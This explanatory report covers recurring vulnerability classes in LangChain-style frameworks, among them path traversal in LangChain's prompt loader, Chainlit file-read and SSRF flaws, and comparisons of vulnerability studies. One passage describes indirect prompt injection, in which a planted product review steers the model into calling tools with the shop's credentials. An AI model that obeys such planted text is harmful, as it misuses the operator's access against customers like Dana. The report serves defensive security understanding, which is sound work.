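# How LLM application frameworks expose files, keys and conversations: the recurring vulnerability classes in LangChain-style libraries

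## What does an LLM application framework do, and what sensitive data can it reach?

An LLM application framework is a software library that connects a large language model (LLM) to prompts, documents, tools, memory and storage. A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look up an order in a shop's database or retain information between conversations. Those tasks require code that fetches the data, passes it to the model and saves the output. Frameworks such as LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex supply much of that code.

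Most security flaws in LLM application frameworks are of kinds that web developers have known for decades, such as opening a file whose name a stranger chose or pasting a stranger's text into a database query. They matter more here because of the data these frameworks can reach. *LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026), a report for the security company Cyera, described three flaws in LangChain and LangGraph that gave access to files, keys and stored conversations, respectively.

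### The libraries and how widely they run

LangChain appeared in 2022 as an open-source project, and the company behind it has the same name. *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the company's products. The original library connects a model to tools and to a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and with what arguments. LangGraph links several agents into one workflow and can require a human to approve sensitive actions. A third library, Deep Agents, adds planning and a virtual file system. The company earns its money from LangSmith, a paid suite that records traces, which are logs of every step an agent took to process a prompt. LlamaIndex, from a different company, has similar features but puts more emphasis on indexing and searching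 documents.

In October 2025 LangChain (2025) reported 90 million downloads a month for LangChain and LangGraph combined, and said that 35 percent of the Fortune 500 used its services. Tokarev put total downloads of LangChain's Python packages at roughly 847 million in late 2025. Shortly after the release of 19 November 2026, langchain-core alone had passed 2.3 billion downloads, with 158 million in the latest 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *langchain-core* page. That count includes downloads by automated build systems, which may fetch the same package again every time a developer changes a line of code, so it doesn't show how many people use the package.

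Counting organisations is a little better. LangChain says that more than 7,000 organisations were on LangSmith in November 2026 (Dina, 2026, *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*). But LangSmith also works with other frameworks, and many teams use the free libraries without it. Tokarev points out that some run LangChain without having chosen it, because another package installed it as a dependency.

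People also still download old versions of langchain-core, and a fix protects only those who install the fixed version. According to pepy.tech, no single release accounted for more than 4.1 percent of downloads over the latest quarter, and version 0.1.53, from a much older series, was downloaded 10.7 million times.

### One request through a support assistant

A small online kettle shop might run its support assistant as a single Python program on a rented server. A customer, Dana, signs in and types, "My kettle from order 1042 leaks. Can I still return it?"

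The program first loads a prompt template, a text with blanks for the question and the supporting material. Developers often keep templates in separate files so they can change the wording without changing the code, and LangChain has functions that load them. The assistant needs only the template folder for this step, but the operating system lets it open any file its account can read. Those files can include the application's settings, receipts that other customers uploaded, and login details that another tool saved to disk.

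Next the program searches the shop's help articles and product reviews for passages about leaks and returns. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a vector database finds passages close in meaning to the question, and the program adds them to the prompt. The program can retrieve any document in the index, including the staff notes if someone indexed the wrong folder. Members of the public wrote some of the indexed text.

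The program then sends the filled-in template over the network to the company that runs the model, along with an API key, a secret string that the company uses to identify and bill the shop. Developers commonly keep such keys in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a running program. The shop's database password and the key for its payment service are probably stored there too, and any code inside the program can read all the variables with one line.

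The model returns a request to use a tool, in this case to look up order 1042. The program runs the lookup on the order database and includes the result in another prompt. Shen, Dai and colleagues, in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, describe this as a loop that continues until the agent has finished the task. Other tools might issue a refund, fetch a web page or run code, and each gives the model access to whatever the tool's credentials permit. LangChain's *Security policy* tells developers to assume that a model may do anything those permissions allow. For example, if a database login allows deletion, any model that can use the login may delete data.

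Finally, the checkpointer saves the program's state so that Dana can continue tomorrow. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers* documentation, LangGraph writes a snapshot at every step and files it under a thread, normally one thread per conversation. By default, each snapshot holds the full value of every field. A toy workflow with two steps leaves four snapshots after one run. If its messages were kept in a list that only grows, Dana's complaint would be in three of the four snapshots. A snapshot's metadata can also hold the output of individual steps, in this case the order record with Dana's address.

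All of this is stored in a database such as SQLite or Postgres, and encryption is optional. One checkpointer serves every customer. In the JavaScript edition, LangChain documents how a developer can list the snapshots of all threads at once by leaving out the thread identifier. This is a deliberate feature for administrators, but it also means that omitting one identifier is enough to retrieve every customer's history. A second component, the store, keeps facts and preferences across conversations. If the shop pays for LangSmith, the traces may hold another copy of what Dana wrote.

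### Which parts an outsider can contact

LangChain is a library that the shop's program imports, so it has no network address of its own. Strangers contact the application, which is the program itself, through its chat window and the web addresses behind it. They can reach a flaw in LangChain only when the program passes their input to the faulty function. The same flaw can therefore be exploitable in one application and unreachable in another that runs the identical version.

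Instead of writing Python, the shop's owner might have used a visual builder such as Langflow, a server application in which users assemble model workflows on screen and store the credentials those workflows need. Operators generally intend a builder's web pages and programming interface for staff, but anyone who can reach its address can send requests to it. A builder on the open internet without a login is at least as exposed as the chat window, and it can give access to more, since it may hold a whole team's workflows and credentials.

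Larger organisations often add a model gateway between their applications and the model companies. The gateway receives each request, attaches the right key, forwards it and tracks the cost. One example is LiteLLM, which Tokarev, citing the security company Wiz, says is present in 36 percent of cloud environments. With a gateway, applications don't need their own model keys, but the keys are collected in one place. A gateway normally serves internal programs, so an outsider can reach it only if its operator left it exposed or if the outsider finds a way to send requests from inside. One way is server-side request forgery (SSRF), which makes a server fetch an address that the outsider chose, often one on the server's internal network.

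### Sources, sinks and trust boundaries

Suppose the shop adds a tool that reads a receipt. Dana types the file's name, the model copies it into the tool's argument, and the tool opens that file in the uploads folder. Security researchers would call Dana's message the source, because untrusted data enters there. Opening the file is the sink, the operation where untrusted data can do harm. A trust boundary separates what outsiders can influence from what the developer controls, and the program has to check data that crosses it before that data reaches the sink.

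Developers easily draw that line in the wrong place, because the tool's argument comes from the model through the shop's own code and can look like internal data. But the model copied the file name from a stranger's message, so the name is still untrusted. The tool should check it just before opening the file. It could use an allowlist, which permits only listed items, in this case the receipts that Dana uploaded. A blocklist, which forbids only listed items, would let through any bad name that its writer didn't think of.

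Aalto University's course material *Defending LLM Systems* recommends separating four kinds of text: trusted system instructions, untrusted user input, untrusted retrieved content, and deterministic tool results. The label "deterministic" can mislead, because an order lookup returns what the shop's database holds, but a tool that fetches a web page returns whatever the page's owner put there. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes tool results among the places where hostile instructions can be hidden.

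### How researchers label flaws

Published flaws carry three labels. A CVE number identifies one vulnerability in one product. A CWE number gives the type of weakness, from a shared catalogue. A CVSS score rates severity from 0 to 10, where 7.0 and above counts as high and 9.0 and above as critical. The base CVSS score doesn't account for the data on a particular server, so a flaw gets the same score whether the server holds test chats or a bank's customer records.

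The weakness types that matter most for frameworks are these:

| Weakness | CWE | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | CWE-22 | A supplied file name leads outside the directory the program meant to allow |
| Unsafe deserialisation | CWE-502 | The program rebuilds objects from data an outsider can influence, so the data decides what the program creates or runs |
| SQL injection | CWE-89 | An outsider's text becomes part of the commands in a database query |
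| Code injection | CWE-94 | An outsider's text becomes part of code that the program runs |
| SSRF | CWE-918 | The server fetches an address that the outsider chose |

Serialisation turns a program's objects into text or bytes for storage, and deserialisation rebuilds them, as the checkpointer does whenever Dana resumes a conversation. Unsafe deserialisation and code injection can both let an outsider run code of their choice on the server, which is called remote code execution. An attacker who can do this has little need for the other vulnerabilities in the list.

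The CWE labels are less tidy than the table suggests. Shen and colleagues found that some CWE entries overlap (CWE-23 and CWE-29 are both special cases of CWE-22) and that some vulnerabilities are mislabeled. The public record for CVE-2024-23752, for example, listed a missing permission check, but the flaw was code injection. The team reclassified every flaw in their collection by hand.

### Two attackers

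Shen and colleagues consider two sorts of attacker, and both fit the kettle shop.

One attacker signs up as a customer and sends crafted requests. These need not go through the chat window, because any program can send requests to the server in any format, including to addresses the shop never documented. Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the server's internal code or set-up, but can guess a good deal from its responses and can pay for the model calls an attack uses. An open-source framework makes guessing easier because anyone can read the library's code and look for functions that open files or run queries.

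The other attacker never contacts the assistant. They might write a product review that includes a sentence addressed to the model. Weeks later, when Dana asks about leaks, the program retrieves the review because it mentions leaks and adds the attacker's sentence to the prompt alongside the shop's own instructions. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call it indirect when the text comes from outside content such as a web page, an email or a document. If the model complies, it may call a tool on the attacker's behalf, during Dana's session and with the shop's credentials.

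One person can take both roles. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a realistic attacker may begin as an ordinary user, plant a web page, wait for the application to retrieve it, and use the agent's behaviour to gain further access.

### One process, three kinds of data

Every step of Dana's request ran in one program, under one account on the server. Operating systems largely grant access by process, so all the code in the program can use the files that the account may read, the environment variables and the open database connection. The template loader doesn't need the database password but can read it, as can the receipt tool and every package that LangChain imports. If any of these has a bug, the faulty code runs with the full rights of the program.

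One disclosure can lead to another. If a path traversal flaw lets an attacker read just the file from which the shop loads its environment variables at start-up, the attacker gets both the model key and the database password. They can use the key to run up the shop's bill. If the database accepts connections from outside (many do not), they can use the password to read the stored conversations, including anything that customers pasted into them.

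An LLM application can also leak data through the model's replies. Whatever ends up in the prompt goes to the model, which writes the reply that the customer reads, so the reply can include text from a file that was loaded by mistake. In an ordinary web program, a flaw that loads the wrong file into memory may show the attacker nothing.

How much data an attacker can reach through a flaw in LangChain depends heavily on the rights of the program around it. Tokarev writes, in a report for Cyera, which sells a product for tracking sensitive data, that everything an organisation's AI touches flows through LangChain. But each of the three flaws in that report exposed only one kind of data, and each needed an application that let outside input reach the faulty function. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make the same point about prompts, where a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot becomes dangerous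 in an agent that can write to a database. LangChain recommends read-only credentials, a single permitted directory for file access, and a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the server. An application with all these protections could still have the path traversal bug, but an attacker who found it might get only a folder of templates.

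## Which vulnerability classes recur, and how often?

Five research teams have collected published flaws in LLM software and sorted them by type. In four of the collections, the most common type is either path traversal or code injection. The other types rank differently from one collection to the next. For example, unsafe deserialisation accounts for 22 flaws in one collection and 3 in another of similar size. Each team sampled a different mix of software, and none covered only LLM application frameworks, so the totals combine flaws in libraries like LangChain with flaws in other software.

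### What the teams counted

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, covered software ranging from model-training tools to chat interfaces. They searched the code-hosting site GitHub for active projects with more than 1,000 stars (user bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), then gathered reports from vulnerability databases, four security companies and huntr, which pays people for finding flaws in AI software. After removing duplicates, irrelevant reports and anything older than ChatGPT, they had 529 flaws in 77 projects. Path traversal was the most common with 121, followed by injection of all kinds with 91 and faulty access control with 76. Only 41 of the 529 were in agent frameworks, the category that includes LangChain, and another 21 were in two RAG frameworks.

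Shen and colleagues studied the 50 most-starred agent applications on GitHub, a group in which they include LangChain and LlamaIndex. They found 221 flaws by searching the CVE database, the projects' own security advisories and GitHub issues, which are public discussion threads. The issues included flaws that developers had fixed quietly and never entered in any database. Code injection was the most common class, with 48 flaws, followed by path traversal with 39 and faulty access control with 35. SSRF and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, had 20 each. SQL injection had 15 and unsafe deserialisation had 3.

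Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched the advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295. The most common CWE label was code injection, with 24 advisories, followed by unsafe deserialisation and command injection (CWE-77), with 22 each. Path traversal had 18. The advisories carried 99 different CWE labels, and the most common one applied to only about 8 percent of them.

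*Security in the Wild*, by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, has the smallest collection, with 50 GitHub advisories. Of these, 21 are for applications built around a model and 29 are for three inference packages, which run models on the user's own hardware. SSRF and cross-site scripting are the most common classes among the applications, while the inference packages mostly have denial-of-service (an attacker makes the program crash or stall) and remote code execution vulnerabilities. Path traversal appears once.

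*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) counts the flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a language model. The team found 2,888 separate vulnerability records in three databases for the 230 open-source components listed on huntr, and five researchers traced how each attack works. They judged 2,772 of the records unrelated to LLMs. Another 75 concerned LLM software but needed no model in the attack, which left 41 that did.

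| Study | Sample | Largest groups | Path traversal | Unsafe deserialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 529 flaws in 77 projects | Path traversal 121, injection 91, access control 76 | 121 | At least 28 |
| Shen and colleagues | 221 flaws in 50 agent applications | Code injection 48, path traversal 39, access control 35 | 39 | 3 |
| Shifat and colleagues | 295 GitHub advisories that matched LLM keywords | Code injection 24, unsafe deserialisation 22, command injection 22 | 18 | 22 |
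| Gomez-Rangel and colleagues | 50 GitHub advisories | Applications: SSRF 6, cross-site scripting 5. Inference packages: denial of service 10, remote code execution 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Ma and colleagues | 41 flaws that need a model, out of 2,888 records | Running generated code 20, running generated queries 7, agent or tool actions 7 | – | – |

Ma and colleagues grouped their 41 flaws by what the model does in the attack, so the last two columns don't apply to them. Adding the totals would probably count some flaws more than once, because the teams drew on many of the same public records.

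### Why the rankings disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of software in each sample. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 210 flaws were in front ends and finished applications and 124 were in tools for logging and managing deployed models, together 63 percent of the total. Such programs typically have web pages for uploading and downloading files, so they routinely handle file names supplied by strangers. Agent frameworks averaged 3.4 known flaws per project, compared with 10 for front ends and 11.3 for the logging and management tools. The 121 path traversal flaws therefore probably reflect web applications built around models more than libraries like LangChain.

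The bounty platform Huntr, which supplied 348 of the 529 flaws, may also have raised the number of path traversal reports. Bounty hunters who are paid per accepted report have a reason to look for flaws that are quick to test, and path traversal is one of the quickest. A hunter can send a file name that leads out of the permitted folder, check the response, and move on to the next project. This is a guess, because none of the five studies checks whether bounty hunters behave this way.

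The number of unsafe deserialisation flaws depends most on which software a team examined. Shifat and colleagues included the names of inference packages, such as vLLM and Ollama, in their search keywords. These packages run models, so they have to load model files, and some common file formats rebuild arbitrary objects on loading. All five deserialisation flaws that Gomez-Rangel and colleagues collected were in inference packages, and Wang and colleagues attribute 28 flaws to loading model files. The agent applications that Shen and colleagues studied mostly leave that job to other software, which would explain why they had only three deserialisation flaws. Keyword searches also return irrelevant results. Of the 295 advisories, 35 concerned packages unrelated to LLMs, such as the WebAssembly runtime wasmtime.

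The ranking of vulnerability classes also depends on how flaws are labelled. Shen and colleagues list code, command and SQL injection and cross-site scripting separately, whereas Wang and colleagues put them all under injection. Under Wang's grouping, injection accounts for 90 of Shen's 221 flaws, or 41 percent, and path traversal is a distant second. In their own data, Wang and colleagues filed 26 injection flaws under "LLM-specific" headings because the attack went through a prompt template or the model's output. Counting those as injection raises its total from 91 to 117. Path traversal gains three in the same way and reaches 124, so its lead over injection shrinks from 30 flaws to seven.

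Shifat and colleagues kept the CWE labels as they found them, which splits command injection between CWE-77 (22 advisories) and CWE-78 (19). If no advisory carried both labels, command injection would total 41 advisories and rank well above code injection. Of the 50 advisories Gomez-Rangel and colleagues studied, 18 had no CWE label.

Even trained researchers disagree about how to classify some flaws. Two members of Wang's team separately labelled the same tenth of the flaws and scored 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After a training session, they scored 0.91 on another tenth. A difference of a few flaws between two classes could easily have come out differently with another pair of labellers.

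### Disclosed flaws and existing flaws

The number of published flaws in a framework depends on how much effort people put into finding and reporting them, as well as on how many exist. Suppose two frameworks each contain 20 undiscovered flaws. A security team spends a month on the first and reports 15, while a student spends an afternoon on the second and reports one. A vulnerability database would then list 15 times as many flaws for the first framework, although both started with the same number.

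Heavy attention to one project can skew vulnerability counts for the whole field. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines 470 advisories for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. That is more than twice the number of flaws that Shen and colleagues found in 50 applications, so any count that included all 470 would mainly describe OpenClaw.

At the other extreme, Gomez-Rangel and colleagues began with 89 popular applications, and all 21 of their application advisories came from ten of them. The other 79 may have been safer, nobody may have examined them closely, or their developers may have fixed flaws without publishing an advisory.

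Maintainers also decide what counts as a flaw. Shen and colleagues quote a LlamaIndex developer who said that a feature that turns questions into SQL will always be open to exploits, and that the project's security policy generally excludes SQL vulnerabilities from bounties and CVE numbers. A count based on CVE records could therefore include very few of these flaws even if many applications had them.

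Year-to-year changes are also hard to interpret because the counts depend on how many advisories GitHub reviews. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports 4,101 reviewed advisories published in 2025, the fewest since 2021. The number fell because GitHub reviewed far fewer old vulnerabilities, and the company warns against concluding that people reported fewer. Help Net Security's *In GitHub's advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* describes a study of 288,604 advisories from 2019 to 2025, of which about 8 percent had completed a review. The reviewed advisories are the ones that feed the scanners developers use to check their dependencies.

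The five counts are good evidence that a class of flaw recurs across separate projects, but they can't show how many flaws an average framework contains or whether LangChain is safer than LlamaIndex.

### Is any of this specific to AI?

Several of the same weaknesses also rank high outside AI. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which covers all kinds of software, lists cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second and path traversal sixth. Shifat and colleagues looked for a new kind of coding weakness in the 295 advisories they studied and found none. Wang and colleagues classified 431 of the 529 flaws they studied as conventional.

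Gomez-Rangel and colleagues are less sure that the old labels suffice, because 15 of 29 advisories for inference packages had no CWE label. Some of those flaws involved features that ordinary programs lack. Prefix caching, for example, reuses earlier work when two prompts begin the same way, and response times can then reveal what another user asked. But other unlabelled flaws were plain memory errors that nobody had classified yet, and the team concludes that LLM software doesn't introduce entirely new classes of vulnerability.

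A CWE label, however, describes the mistake in the code but not how the attacker reached it. Shifat and colleagues give the example of an advisory for the package spacy-llm. Its label, code injection, is correct, but it doesn't show that the attack ran through a prompt template. When they checked 100 of their advisories against a list of LLM risks from the security organisation OWASP, they found prompt injection in 18 and excessive agency, meaning that a model had more freedom or permissions than was safe, in 20.

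How many flaws are specific to AI depends on what "specific" means. Shen and colleagues call 82 of their 221 flaws agent-specific, which is 37.1 percent. Ma and colleagues found that 41 of 2,888 records needed a model in the attack, which is 1.4 percent. Three bugs in the kettle shop show how the definitions differ:

- The receipt tool opens whatever file name the model copies from a customer's message. Both teams would count this bug, because the attack passes through the model.
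- The help search pastes the customer's question straight into a database query. Shen and colleagues would count it, because they include any attack that has to involve retrieval, prompt management or the model. Ma and colleagues would not, because the attack works with the model switched off.
- The chat history page fails to check who is signed in. Neither team would count it, but Gomez-Rangel and colleagues would. They go by the consequences, and their definition covers any flaw that exposes LLM-related data or interferes with the model's work.

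Shen's published root causes show roughly how much of the gap comes from the definition. In 52 of the 82 flaws, the program passed the model's output to a tool without proper checks. In seven more, specific model output exploited a badly written parser, and in three the model's output contained a script that ran in a browser. These 62 would roughly satisfy Ma's definition. Many of the remaining 20, which involve retrieval (12), prompt handling (5) and the model's configuration or errors (3), would not. Counting only the 62 lowers Shen's share from 37 percent to about 28 percent, still about twenty times Ma's figure.

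The rest of the gap comes mainly from differences in the samples. Shen and colleagues chose agents, which act on what a model writes, and many of them run code. Ma and colleagues started from everything listed on huntr, including general computing frameworks that involve no model. Excluding the 2,772 records they judged unrelated to LLMs raises their share to 41 of 116, or 35 percent. This is close to Shen's 37 percent partly by luck, since it depends on a strict view of what is related to LLMs. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, accepted 348 flaws from huntr alone as belonging to LLM software.

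Ma and colleagues also excluded cases with too little evidence and relied on database records, whereas Shen and colleagues searched discussion threads as well. This may be why Ma's team found fewer model-dependent flaws in 230 components than Shen's team found in 50 agent applications.

Wang and colleagues fall in between, with 98 "LLM-specific" flaws, or 18.5 percent. More than half of these concern how model files, prompt templates and datasets are handled, including the 28 cases of unsafe deserialisation. Ma and colleagues object to counting such flaws. A malicious model file does its damage as the program loads it, before the model produces any output, and security researchers had studied that weakness long before LLMs. By the same standard, they found that only 11 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities in an earlier dataset, LLMSCBench, needed a model. In Wang's collection, just 24 flaws (4.5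 percent) worked through the model's output. Two of the examples the team gives are in LlamaIndex and LangChain.

Some of the attacks are therefore specific to AI, although the coding mistakes are not. Flaws that attackers exploit through a model make up a few percent or less of those in broad collections of AI software, but probably more than a quarter of the ones published for popular agents.

They also tend to be severe. Of Ma's 41 flaws, 51.2 percent were rated critical. The paper's abstract and main text disagree on how much higher this is than the share in other LLM software (15.5 and 28.8 percentage points), so it is safer to compare the shares themselves. About a fifth of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected were critical, as were 8 of the 50 in Gomez-Rangel's collection. The flaws in Ma's sample are probably more severe because many of them let an attacker execute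 code. In 20 of the 41, the program runs code that the model wrote, and code injection had the highest average CVSS score of any class in Shen's sample, 9.24, whether or not a model was involved.

Attackers can also reach keys and conversations without going through the model. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues classed three application flaws as LLM-specific based on their consequences. One leaked an Ollama token, one leaked an API key through a configuration file, and one let outsiders access users' chats. The causes were missing or inadequate access checks.

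## How can a supplied file name or web address expose a server's files?

Path traversal usually starts with a useful feature that takes a file name from outside the program, joins it to a folder name, and opens the resulting file.

The kettle shop's server might hold these files:

```
/srv/kettle/
├── .env                  (model key, database password)
├── settings.json         (payment-service key)
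├── chats.sqlite          (saved conversations)
├── templates/
│   ├── returns.txt
│   ├── examples.json
│   └── latest  →  /srv/kettle/uploads
├── templates-staff/
│   └── discounts.txt
└── uploads/
    └── receipt-1042.txt
```

### How a path leads out of a folder

The operating system follows a path one segment at a time, from left to right. An absolute path begins with a slash and starts at the top of the file system. A relative path starts in the program's working folder, or in another folder if the program has joined the path to it. The segment `..` means the folder one level up. A symbolic link, such as `latest` in the tree above, points to another location, and the system continues from there.

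Suppose the assistant joins every supplied name to `/srv/kettle/templates`:

| Supplied name | File that opens | Inside `templates`? |
|---|---|---|
| `returns.txt` | `/srv/kettle/templates/returns.txt` | Yes |
| `../settings.json` | `/srv/kettle/settings.json` | No |
| `../templates-staff/discounts.txt` | `/srv/kettle/templates-staff/discounts.txt` | No |
| `/srv/kettle/settings.json` | `/srv/kettle/settings.json` | No |
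| `latest/receipt-1042.txt` | `/srv/kettle/uploads/receipt-1042.txt` | No |

The absolute path in the fourth row works because Python's path library discards the developer's folder, `/srv/kettle/templates`, when it joins that folder to an absolute path.

The assistant's account has permission to read all of these files, so the operating system allows all five requests and the program must check them itself.

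### The flaw in LangChain's prompt loader

LangChain can load a prompt from a configuration, which is a set of named fields stored in a file or database. One kind of prompt, the few-shot prompt, shows the model worked examples before the real question. Its `examples` field can hold the examples themselves or the name of a file that contains them. Because of the flaw CVE-2026-34070, LangChain opened whatever file such a field named.

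Tokarev, who reported the flaw, traced it through the code. The function `load_prompt_from_config` passes the configuration to a loader for that type of prompt. If `examples` holds a list, the loader uses the list. If it holds text, the loader treats the text as a path, opens the file, and only then checks the file extension to decide how to parse it. The loader replaces the path in `examples` with the parsed contents, and LangChain builds the prompt from the result. The loader never checks whether the path is inside a permitted folder.

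GitHub's advisory, reproduced in the vulnerability database OSV as *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* (2026), lists five fields in all with this problem. Three supply pieces of template text and accept `.txt` files. The other two, `examples` and `example_prompt_path`, accept `.json`, `.yaml` and `.yml` files.

The file's contents still have to get from the program's memory to the attacker. Tokarev imagines a platform where users share prompts. An attacker publishes a helpful-looking few-shot prompt whose `examples` field names a file of Docker credentials on the server, and another user loads it. The attacker gets the credentials only if the platform displays the loaded prompt or the model repeats some of it in a reply that the attacker can read. Tokarev omits this condition when concluding that the attacker now has the credentials. A credentials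 file also isn't a list of question-and-answer pairs, so LangChain may stop with an error when it tries to build the prompt.

Text files are easier to steal because the whole file becomes the template. Only one of the advisory's three demonstrations prints the stolen contents, and it uses a text file.

### What the limit on file types prevents

The loader returns the contents only of files whose names end in `.txt`, `.json`, `.yaml` or `.yml`. In the kettle shop, this restriction protects `.env`, the conversations in `chats.sqlite`, the assistant's Python source and most private login keys. It does not protect `settings.json` or the staff discounts.

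Tokarev argues that the limit hardly helps, because organisations keep their most sensitive settings in exactly these formats. The advisory supports much of this, listing Docker and Azure credentials, configuration files for Kubernetes (which runs containers across many servers), and secrets that cloud platforms place on the server as text files. Two of Tokarev's examples are doubtful. Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, writes its state files in JSON but by default gives them the ending `.tfstate`, and Amazon's command-line tools keep credentials in a file with no ending. The loader checks a file's name, not its contents, so it would return neither.

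The attacker also has to know or guess the file's name, since the flaw doesn't let them list a folder's contents. That is a small obstacle for a file like Docker's, which has the same name and usual location on most machines. The attacker can read files but not change them. The flaw's CVSS score is 7.5, which according to OSV takes the limit on file types into account.

### Which applications it exposes

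An application is exposed only if it calls `load_prompt` or `load_prompt_from_config` with a configuration that an outsider can influence. The kettle shop wrote its own templates, and Dana can't influence which file the assistant loads, so this attack wouldn't work there. If the shop let suppliers upload prompt configurations for their products, any supplier could try it. The advisory mentions low-code AI builders and programming interfaces that pass configurations straight to the loader.

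It is unclear how many applications use the two functions. Tokarev calls them public and documented, while the advisory describes them as "undocumented legacy APIs". They are public in the sense that any program can import them, and LangChain's own tests use this kind of configuration. The extent of the exposure depends on how many applications accept configurations from outsiders, which neither account estimates.

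Some organisations received the faulty code inside other products. The official CVE record, MITRE's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* (2026), includes a list from the software company Red Hat, which issued updates for its Ansible Automation Platform 2.5 and OpenShift AI 3.3 and marked OpenShift Lightspeed as affected. The list shows that these products contained a vulnerable langchain-core, but not that an outsider could reach the prompt loader through them.

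### Which version contains the repair

Tokarev's report is inconsistent about which langchain-core release fixed the path traversal flaw. It recommends installing 0.3.81 or 1.2.5, or anything later, to fix both path traversal and the deserialisation flaw, but its timeline lists 1.2.22 as the release that fixed path traversal.

Tokarev reported the deserialisation and path traversal flaws on the same day, 10 December 2025. LangChain fixed deserialisation 13 days later, in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, but took 106 days to fix path traversal. GitHub's advisory for path traversal lists both of those versions as affected and gives 1.2.22 as the fixed version. A team that followed the advice to install 0.3.81 or 1.2.5 would therefore still have the path traversal flaw in the prompt loader.

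Sources disagree on whether version 0.3.86 fixes the flaw for teams still on the older 0.3 series. The security company Snyk's *langchain-core@0.3.84* lists it as the first fixed version in that series, and a page from the performance-testing service CodSpeed, *backport path-traversal fix to v0.3*, confirms that LangChain merged the fix into its 0.3 code. But the Python advisory database's entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2193* (2026), lists 0.3.86 as affected. That entry defines a single affected range, everything below 1.2.22, which would include 0.3.86 whether or not it had the fix. Snyk is therefore probably right, but a scanner that relies on the Python entry may still report 0.3.86 as vulnerable.

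The repaired loader rejects absolute paths and any path containing `..`, unless the developer sets `allow_dangerous_paths`. LangChain has also marked the old functions for removal in version 2.0.0 and recommends newer loading functions that don't read files from disk.

### LangChain had made the mistake before

Two years earlier, GitHub had published an advisory for a similar flaw in `load_chain`, a function that fetches ready-made workflow configurations. LangChain intended it to use only one GitHub repository. According to GCVE's *LangChain directory traversal vulnerability* (2024), an outsider who controlled the last part of the path could use `..` to escape that restriction (CVE-2024-28088). Web addresses have segments like file paths, so enough `..` segments can lead from LangChain's repository to someone else's on the same site.

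The program would then build a workflow from the stranger's configuration. According to GCVE, this could disclose an API key or allow remote code execution. For example, the configuration might name the stranger's own server as the model provider, and the program would send its key there with the next request. GitHub nonetheless rated the flaw low severity. The flaw is fixed in langchain-core 0.1.29 according to OSV's *CVE-2024-28088* (2024), but in 0.1.30 according to GitHub's advisory, so 0.1.30 is the safer minimum.

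An April 2024 advisory covered LocalFileStore, which saves pieces of data as files in a chosen folder. The program gives each piece a key, and LocalFileStore turned that key into a file name. If the shop cached answers under a name that the customer typed, the customer would choose part of the file's path. Safety's *langchain vulnerable to path traversal* (2024) explains that the store never checked whether the resulting path stayed inside the folder, so an absolute path was enough to reach files outside it. LangChain fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-3571, in version 0.0.353 of the langchain package.

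GitLab's *CVE-2024-3571* (2024) describes an attacker who can write files as well as read them. Writing can be much worse, because an attacker who replaces one of the program's own files may get the server to run their code. The CVSS score of 6.5 doesn't reflect this risk, since it is based on a high impact on confidentiality and no impact on integrity, which covers altered data.

These repairs corrected individual functions but left the same mistake elsewhere in the library. The list of versions affected by CVE-2026-34070 includes langchain-core 0.1.30, the release that contained the `load_chain` repair, and every earlier release back to 0.0.1.

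### Chainlit opened files for anyone who was signed in

Other projects have had similar flaws, including a path traversal flaw in the visual builder Langflow that attackers have exploited. In Chainlit, a framework for building chat pages that can run in front of LangChain, an attacker didn't need to escape from a folder. *ChainLeak* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), a report for the security company Zafran, described two flaws caused by one missing check.

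In Chainlit, an element is a piece of content attached to a message, such as an image or a PDF. The server can create an element by copying a file from a path on its own disk. Developers can also define custom elements, such as a form, whose state the user's browser sends back to the server. When an update arrived, Chainlit checked that the element's type was "custom" but accepted all its other fields, including the path, without checking them.

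A signed-in attacker could therefore send an update with any path on the server. Chainlit copied the file at that path into the attacker's session, where the attacker could download it. This flaw, CVE-2026-22218, was considerably more useful to an attacker than the one in LangChain's prompt loader because it had no limit on file types and didn't depend on the model repeating anything.

In the kettle shop, it would expose `.env` and `chats.sqlite` too. Linux also makes a running program's environment variables available as a readable file, so an attacker could read keys that the shop never wrote to disk. Zaban and Shani point out that these variables may include the secret Chainlit uses to sign its login tokens. An attacker who has that secret and knows another user's identifier can forge a token and take over the account.

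The flaw can expose more data if developers configure LangChain to save a cache of model calls on the Chainlit server, so that a repeated question doesn't require another call. The cache is a single file containing all users' prompts and replies. Zaban and Shani used the flaw to read one user's conversations from another user's account, and note that an attacker could fetch the file periodically to collect new ones.

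Elements also had a field for a web address, which led to CVE-2026-22219, an SSRF flaw. If Chainlit used its storage option based on the database library SQLAlchemy, the server fetched the address in that field and saved the response, which the attacker could then retrieve through Chainlit. The address could be that of an internal service, which may accept requests from the server without a password.

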